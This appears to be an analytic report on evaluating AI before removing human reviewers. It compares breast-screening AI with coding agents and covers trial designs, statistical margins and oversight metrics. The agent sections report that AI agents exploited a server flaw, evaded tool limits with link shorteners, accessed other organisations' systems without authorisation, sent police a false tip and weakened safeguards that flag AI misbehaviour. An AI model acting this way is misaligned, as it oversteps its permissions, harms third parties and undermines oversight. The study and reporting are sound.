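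METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a randomised experiment with 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI, and for those they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

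The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading, testing and discarding code. METR also had an agent work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects. Its code passed the human-written tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use without changes, because of missing documentation, inadequate testing or poor quality. A benchmark that counts only passed tests would have scored those 38% as successes and left out most of what the reviewer contributed.

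The tools have since improved a great deal, and they now seem to help programmers more. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had therefore kept some tasks out of the trial, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. American radiologists had adopted CAD so widely that researchers ran out of non-users to compare them with, and the same thing was happening with programmers within a year of the trial's start.

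### What an agent's unaided success rate measures

Programmers now often hand a whole task to an AI agent, which carries it out through actions such as editing files, running code or visiting websites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how agents are changing the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

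This is much closer to standalone performance than to uplift. It does not show how much faster a researcher works with agents, because a researcher may save hours on a task that the agent only half finishes, or lose hours checking one that it completes. But it is not quite standalone performance, since researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they learn to hand over only what agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI warns that the tasks did change. The rate also varies greatly by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

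OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, found that over the previous six months a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agent might have finished some of those tasks anyway, and badly judged interventions may have spoiled other tasks, so this figure does not measure the value of the researchers' oversight. Measuring that would require leaving the agent alone on a random share of the tasks where a researcher wanted to step in.

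A program also judged whether each task had succeeded, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the agents' subtle failures were more likely to be left out, the success rates are too high.

Evidence about uplift at AI companies is less direct. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Such self-reports can be wrong, as METR's developers were confident that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The Rundown AI describes a better measure, METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and even if the estimate is right,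 it describes researchers and agents working together.

### Approval rates, and errors that surface months later

Many agents ask permission before doing something risky, which produces a record of how often people say no. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests. That could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, or that people click "yes" without reading. Here are two invented groups of reviewers who each see 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful:

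| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 45 | 4 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 25 | 66 |
| Harmful actions approved | 5 | 46 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The careful reviewers stop nine in ten harmful actions. The careless ones do about as well as someone who rejects 7% of requests at random. The selective labels problem arises again here, because to tell the two groups apart, researchers need to know which actions were harmful, including those that never happened because reviewers rejected them.

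Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, so fewer rejections do not necessarily mean weaker oversight.

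Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a second AI that blocks dangerous actions. In the company's tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The approval rate cannot show whether this is better than asking people, because nobody had measured how many of those 52 actions users would have stopped.

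When no person checks each action, mistakes can take a long time to surface. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. One form was a police tip line. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18 and that the company did not discover this for more than two months. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

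More serious errors also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records of the model's work. That search missed a set of records, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only after staff found the missing set in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. At one minute per record, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. Checking AI at this scale therefore requires some use of AI, but the checker may overlook the same things as the agent, much as an AI that missed a cancer in one screening round may miss it again in the next.

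### Where the comparison with mammography breaks down

A mammogram stays the same whatever the reader decides, so researchers can score the AI and the reader on the same exam. But each action an agent takes changes what comes next. If a reviewer stops an agent after a mistake at the fifth step, nobody sees the sixth, which might have corrected the mistake or made it much worse. Researchers therefore cannot compare reviewers and agents simply by replaying the record.

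Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent gets through 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. Many errors can be undone, and good agents fix their own, so the actual success rate may be much higher. But an early error can also spread to later steps. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after publishing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

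When a woman is wrongly recalled after a mammogram, further tests can show that she is healthy. Some of an AI agent's actions cannot be undone, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. A reviewer who stops the few disastrous ones could be worth keeping even if they wrongly reject many harmless actions. An average success rate would not show this benefit, just as a count of cancers does not show which tumours were dangerous.

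Agents can also interfere with the people and programs that check them. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of its coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. Mammography software can mislead a radiologist, but it cannot stop a second reader from checking the mammogram. A low number of rejections or alarms is therefore weaker evidence of good performance for an agent than for mammography software, because the agent may have interfered with the checks.

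Finally, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually settle whether a woman had cancer. But for much of what AI agents do, such as choosing a research direction or designing a program, experts may disagree about the right result even after seeing all the consequences. The reviewer's preferences then become part of the standard, so experts can disagree about whether a rejection corrected the agent or wrongly overruled it.

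## How to design an evaluation before removing the reviewer

A service that wants to remove a reviewer can avoid many of these gaps in the evidence by stating exactly what it hopes to show and keeping the right records from the start.

### Stating the claim

"The AI is safe without a radiologist" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be: "At our four sites, version 3 of the program will clear digital mammograms that score below 2.5, and nobody will read them. Two radiologists now read every exam. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared exams will show a cancer that the two radiologists would have found." This specifies the cases, the AI's decision, the score cutoff and the current reading arrangement, and changing any of these can change the result.

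The choice of cases can affect an evaluation's result. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. The share that the software handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, depending largely on whether the X-rays came from an ordinary population or from people more likely to be ill.

The evidence has to match the decision the AI will make, whether that is clearing an exam, flagging it for a person, or recalling the woman directly. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the German simulation described earlier, let the AI's confident decisions stand as if no radiologist had seen them, which suits a claim about autonomous use. It is weaker evidence about the other exams, for which it used the radiologists' original decisions.

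The service should fix the software's threshold using exams that it will not include in the test. In the London arbitration experiment, the developer set each centre's threshold on 10,000 local exams, as it would before a real installation. Warren and colleagues then removed every exam of the women in those sets before choosing their sample.

### Four records for every exam

For each exam, the service needs the radiologist's decision before seeing the AI's output, the output itself, the final decision, and the truth after follow-up. Here is an invented set of 1,000 women with cancer:

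| Radiologist before seeing the AI | AI | Final decision | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flag | Recall | 650 |
| Recall | Flag | No recall | 10 |
| Recall | Clear | Recall | 70 |
| Recall | Clear | No recall | 30 |
| No recall | Flag | Recall | 60 |
| No recall | Flag | No recall | 80 |
| No recall | Clear | Recall | 5 |
| No recall | Clear | No recall | 95 |

Everything else follows by addition:

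| Measure | Calculation | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 650 + 10 + 70 + 30 | 760 |
| AI alone | 650 + 10 + 60 + 80 | 800 |
| Team | 650 + 70 + 60 + 5 | 785 |
| Uplift | 785 − 760 | +25 |
| Corrections | 70 + 5 | 75 |
| Mistaken overrules | 10 + 80 | 90 |
| Oversight value | 75 − 90 | −15 |

The AI helps the radiologists, but they find fewer extra cancers than they lose by overruling it. However, in the 30 cases in the fourth row, the radiologist had found the cancer and then dropped the recall after the AI cleared the exam. If the service stopped radiologists from doing that, the team would find 815 cancers and the oversight value would be plus 15. A negative oversight value can therefore be a reason to change how radiologists use the AI before deciding whether to remove them.

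The service needs the same table for healthy women. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, it has to screen about 167,000 women to include 1,000 with cancer. Suppose the AI alone would recall 6.5% of the healthy women and the team recalls 3.5%. The radiologists then spare about 5,000 women a false alarm, or roughly 330 for each of the 15 cancers lost.

Writing down a first decision takes time and may change how carefully readers examine the images, so a service could ask for it on a random share of exams. The evaluation also needs a fixed definition of who had cancer. The ISRCTN entry for the British research on Google's AI counts a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirms it within 39 months of the screen. It counts a woman as healthy only if she has a second negative screen at least 31 months after the first.

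The service should check every woman for cancer equally thoroughly, whether or not she was recalled. According to the *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), most retrospective studies are biased because they don't use the same method to determine whether each woman had cancer. Records of rejected alerts are especially valuable. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to learn which rejected alerts were missed cancers, and they can do this only because the software logged each alert and the response to it.

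Other details help explain the errors. According to its ISRCTN entry, the British trial EDITH will record the AI's threshold, the exams the AI fails to read, each reader's experience, reading time and the length of each batch.

### What each design can measure

No single study design measures everything the service needs to know:

| Design | Uplift | How the AI does alone | Harm to patients whom nobody reviews |
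|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly withholding the AI's output | Yes | Only within limits | No |
| Silent running | No | Compared with unaided readers, as far as follow-up allows | No |
| Paired pathway | Only for the pathway as a whole | Yes, for cancers that the other pathway finds | No |
| AI-only arm | Only if other arms test people with and without AI | Yes | Yes |
| Inserting known errors | No | No, but it shows how often reviewers catch errors | No |

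Randomly withholding the AI adds little work, since radiologists read each exam as usual. It is also lawful wherever a person has to make the final decision. It becomes harder to justify ethically as evidence accumulates that the AI appears to help, because withholding it may lead to a missed diagnosis. Radiologists may also apply what they learn from the AI to exams they read without it. Randomly assigning whole clinic days, as EDITH does, reduces switching between methods but does not prevent this carryover. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that researchers could add a group in which the AI decides alone, which would remove the need for the wide limits described earlier.

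Running the AI silently costs even less and changes nobody's care, but this raises an ethical problem because the AI may flag a cancer without anyone who can act on it seeing the flag. A service should decide beforehand whether separate reviewers will look at the highest-scoring exams after the routine decision. It could also offer further tests to a random sample of women whom only the AI flagged, which would show how many of those flags are right without depending on a reader's opinion. But if the rate resembled Aberdeen's, about 120 women would need tests for each cancer found.

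A paired pathway protects women best because the ordinary readers still check every exam. It also takes the most reading. In AITIC, the Spanish trial, the two pathways together needed 85,370 readings, 36% more than double reading alone. A paired pathway also cannot show what effect a delayed diagnosis would have had.

Only an AI-only arm can show how the software performs without a reader, but that arm is also the hardest to justify, since some women will get a later diagnosis than they otherwise would. EDITH includes women unless they opt out, but a person will read every exam in that trial. For an arm with no reader, an ethics committee might well insist on active consent, and the women who agree may differ from those who don't. Law and custom are also obstacles. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables* cites legal and ethical reasons, as well as patients'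 preferences, for always having a radiologist make the final interpretation.

Such a trial also has to be very large. Halving MASAI's margin, to a 10% increase in interval cancers, would require nearly four times as many women for the same statistical power, or about 390,000.

Inserting known errors helps when reviewers see too few real ones to measure how many they catch. A radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year will see about 30 cancers, and an AI that misses 10% of cancers will miss about three of them. Adding 50 stored exams on which the AI missed a cancer gives a usable estimate of how many of its misses the radiologist catches. But it raises the number of cancers the radiologist sees from 30 to 80, which may make them more alert than usual. The service should use only stored exams, never false output on a current patient's images, and should tell radiologists that such tests will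 happen. The test does not measure how often the AI errs in practice, so the service has to combine it with one of the other designs.

### How many cleared exams it takes to show that misses are rare

Suppose that a service finds no missed cancer among n cleared exams. If the true rate of missed cancers is π and the exams are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − π)^n. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which for large n is close to a simple rule:

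- Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that the AI misses fewer than 1 cancer in 10,000 cleared exams, a service therefore needs 30,000 cleared exams with complete follow-up and no misses. Each miss raises the number:

| Missed cancers found | Cleared exams needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |
| 10 | 169,600 |

Planning on finding no misses would be optimistic. Even if the true miss rate were 1 in 20,000, half the target, a sample of 30,000 cleared exams would contain no misses only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of proving that the rate meets the target, the service would need nearly 200,000 cleared exams.

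The rule also assumes that the service would notice every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the same rule for drug side effects, advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the check catches only three in four missed cancers, finding none in 30,000 exams rules out only a rate above 1 in 7,500. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the service needs 40,000 exams. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. If women with very dense breasts account for 3,000 of the 30,000 cleared exams, finding no misses among them rules out only a rate above 1 in 1,000 for that group. The rule also assumes that misses are independent. A fault in one machine that spoils a whole week of images would break that assumption, and a sample from a week without the fault would not show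 how many cancers the software would miss during one.

A "miss" also has to be a cancer that a reader could have caught. In MASAI, almost 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer after ordinary double reading. The rate will be lower among women with low-scoring exams, but probably still above 1 in 10,000, so an AI could fail the target even if it cleared exactly the exams that two radiologists would have cleared. Having two radiologists read the cleared exams without seeing the AI's output gives a direct count of the cancers they would have found. For cancers diagnosed later, a panel can review the old images, mixed with healthy women's images, and judge whether a reader should have recalled the woman.

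### How much worse is acceptable?

An AI that clears exams without a human reading them cannot find extra cancers in those exams, so the service has to decide in advance how many additional missed cancers it will accept. This margin should depend on how many extra cancers the removed reader finds. The European panel estimated that a second reader finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women. With a margin of one per 1,000, an AI could be accepted as a replacement even if it missed as many cancers as the second reader had added. A margin of 0.25 per 1,000 would preserve at least three-quarters of that gain.

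Margins can also add up. Suppose one trial shows that a reader with AI is at most five points less sensitive than two readers, and a second trial shows that AI alone is at most five points less sensitive than a reader with AI. Both trials succeed, but the service may have lost as much as ten points of sensitivity. Evaluators should therefore compare each new arrangement with the original one, or at least keep the total allowable loss fixed.

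An evaluation needs a separate margin for extra recalls. EDITH allows no more than two per 1,000 women, a limit its researchers set in consultation with patient and public representatives, according to ISRCTN. The five-point specificity margin in the British study of stored exams would allow about 50 per 1,000.

A small margin for recalls also matters for staff workload. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) explains that the further tests after a recall need a much larger workforce than reading X-rays does. Suppose an AI clears 60,000 of 100,000 exams, saving two 25-second readings per exam, or about 830 hours in total. If it also causes 200 extra recalls that each take three hours of staff time, those recalls use up 600 of the hours saved.

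An AI can meet a well-chosen margin on average accuracy and still make more of the rare, severe errors. For example, two radiologists might miss 150 of 1,000 cancers, including 6 large, obvious ones, while an AI misses 130, including 24 large, obvious ones. The AI's sensitivity is two percentage points higher, but it misses four times as many obvious cancers.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* found that, among men who had surgery, the AI had nearly four times the radiologists' odds of calling an exam negative when significant cancer was present. The UK National Screening Committee's 2022 approach asks for information on interval cancers and the kinds of cancer found, because sensitivity alone is not informative enough. Its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) also raises the opposite concern, that an AI may find cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

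Before the test begins, a service can list the errors it considers intolerable, such as clearing a mammogram that shows a visible invasive tumour larger than 20 mm, and set a separate limit for them. For an AI agent, the list might include deleting data that has no backup. These errors are rarer than misses in general, so testing for them requires even larger samples under the rule of three.

### Withdrawing the reader in stages

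An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, shows why a service should start with a narrow class of exams. If the AI had cleared exams with a score of 1 or 2 out of 10, radiologists would have had 17% less to read, and 1% of the cancers would have gone unread. Clearing scores up to 5 would have cut the reading by 47% but left 7% of the cancers unread. Each point of reading saved by adding scores 3 to 5 would have left more than three times as many cancers unread as each point saved with scores 1 and 2. The test set included many added cancers, so the workload figures would differ in a clinic, but the same pattern is likely.

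The service could first run the software silently until the threshold works on every machine and enough cleared exams have passed the test for rare misses. It could then remove one of the two readers from the lowest-scoring exams and, if nothing goes wrong, the other. If it later adds more exams to this group, it should test the added exams separately, because good results on the easiest exams would hide poor results on the harder ones.

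When routine reading of the cleared exams ends, radiologists should still read a random sample of them. These exams should appear unlabeled in the ordinary worklist, since a radiologist who knows that the AI has cleared an exam may give it less attention. A 5% sample from one site would contain far too few cancers to serve as a warning if the AI leaves one findable cancer in 4,300 cleared exams, as in PRAIM's group without AI.

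At the scale of Vara's German customers, with about 142,000 cleared exams a month, the same 5% would reveal about five missed cancers every three months. A rule to stop at ten would then work as follows:

| True rate of missed cancers | Expected in three months | Chance of a stop in three months |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 | 3% |
| Doubled | 10 | 54% |
| Tripled | 15 | 93% |

This rule would cause a false stop about once in eight years. It would catch a doubling within six months about 79% of the time, though many women would have had an unread cancer by then. Services therefore need to pool their audits. They also need faster signals, such as the share of exams cleared on each machine. Vara's monitoring system and the London silent run show that this share can be tracked from the first days.

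Sampling cleared exams more heavily near the threshold finds more missed cancers for the same amount of reading. If half of the missed cancers are in the highest-scoring fifth of the cleared exams, radiologists could read 15% of that fifth and 2.5% of the rest. They would still read 5% of the cleared exams overall, but would find 8.75% of the missed cancers instead of the 5% expected from uniform sampling. To estimate the total, each cancer found in the highest-scoring fifth counts as about 7 and each found in the rest counts as 40, so one unexpected cancer among the lower-scoring exams can change the estimate sharply.

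Changes to software or equipment require a new test. For a software update, the service can run both versions on a locked set of stored exams, which the developer should not have access to, and look at every cancer that moves from one side of the threshold to the other. Stored exams cannot show how the AI handles images from a new machine, so a new machine requires a return to silent running, with people reading every exam from it in the meantime. Ciurescu and colleagues likewise conclude that a programme cannot adopt pooled accuracy figures from other places without validating the AI locally.

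This works only if enough radiologists remain to take over when the AI is stopped for crossing a limit. EDITH's researchers also plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout, but their trial will not show how it works without a reader.

### The reviewer's other work

Besides deciding whom to recall, a reader does other work that accuracy studies often leave out, such as spotting technical problems with the images. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues excluded 175 women, 1.0% of those who attended, because they had been called back for new images after a technical problem. That is nearly as many women as were found to have cancer. If an AI only checks images for cancer, someone else has to notice when the breast was badly positioned or the image was blurred.

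The AI's exclusion criteria in Aberdeen kept it from reading another 10.4% of exams. A service that leaves these exams out of its results will overestimate both the AI's accuracy for the whole service and the time it saves.

Readers also compare new images with old ones, and the Aberdeen reviewers dismissed more than half of the AI's extra flags this way. A newer AI may also compare images, but the service should test it separately on women with earlier mammograms. Incidental findings are also easy to forget. EDITH will count cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), which a program built to find cancer might not flag.

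Responsibility is harder to test. When a radiologist signs a report, a patient knows whose judgement to question. Before removing the radiologist, the service should name the person responsible for exams the AI clears, decide who tells a woman that the AI missed her cancer, and settle whether the manufacturer or the hospital pays compensation. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines that define the setting in which AI-supported reading may replace human double reading and assess the legal implications.

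### How much proof is enough?

People who agree on all these measurements may still disagree about who has to prove what, and some want prospective trials that measure patient outcomes. The UK National Screening Committee's 2022 approach requires prospective studies because both stored exams and laboratory reading can mislead. Ciurescu and colleagues argue that the evidence needed to support autonomous replacement does not exist. They ask for randomised trials in a second health system and long follow-up for interval cancers and deaths. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* adds that finding more cancers with AI has not yet been shown to improve health. According to AJMC, MASAI's researchers also declined to treat their good results as support for replacing people, because at least one radiologist still read every exam.

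Others object that evidence from randomised trials will always arrive too late. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* accepts that such trials are the gold standard but argues that it is impractical to run one for every vendor, version and prototype. It says health services need a quick and rigorous way to evaluate new tools and updates on stored exams. The EDITH trial is unlikely to report full results before the end of 2031, and by then the companies will have replaced the software several times.

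Patient outcomes are also a weak test of whether the AI can clear the exams it rates least suspicious, because even a large trial could miss the harm. In a trial of 400,000 women, half might be assigned to a group where the AI clears 57% of exams unread. At PRAIM's rate, it would clear about 26 cancers that radiologists would have found. Even if one in ten of these delays proved fatal, the trial could not detect the two or three extra deaths. If all 26 became interval cancers, they would add about 7% to the 350 or so expected in that group, so the trial could still meet MASAI's 20% margin. In a paired study, researchers would count the 26 cancers directly.

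Paired data on the cleared exams miss other effects, such as a change in how radiologists read the remaining exams or a slow loss of skill. The most sensible plan is to run one randomised trial for each new kind of pathway, then paired tests for new versions and machines.

How much proof to demand should also depend on what happens to women while the service waits for it. Suppose that 100,000 women are due for screening, 6 in 1,000 have a cancer that radiologists can find, and the programme can manage only 100,000 readings:

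| Arrangement | Women screened | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every exam | 50,000 | 300 |
| One or two radiologists read every exam, as in MASAI | 87,000 | 522 |
| AI clears 57%, two radiologists read the rest | 100,000 | 587 |

In this example, readers are equally accurate with and without AI, and the AI clears exams containing 13 cancers that they would have found. Letting the AI clear exams finds 287 more cancers than double reading, which is a strong argument against waiting years for a perfect trial. But it finds only 65 more than the MASAI arrangement, which keeps a person on every exam. If there were enough radiologists to read everything, the only effect of letting the AI clear exams would be to miss those 13 cancers. A shortage of readers therefore justifies accepting weaker evidence only to the extent that using AI with fewer readers per exam cannot relieve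 it.
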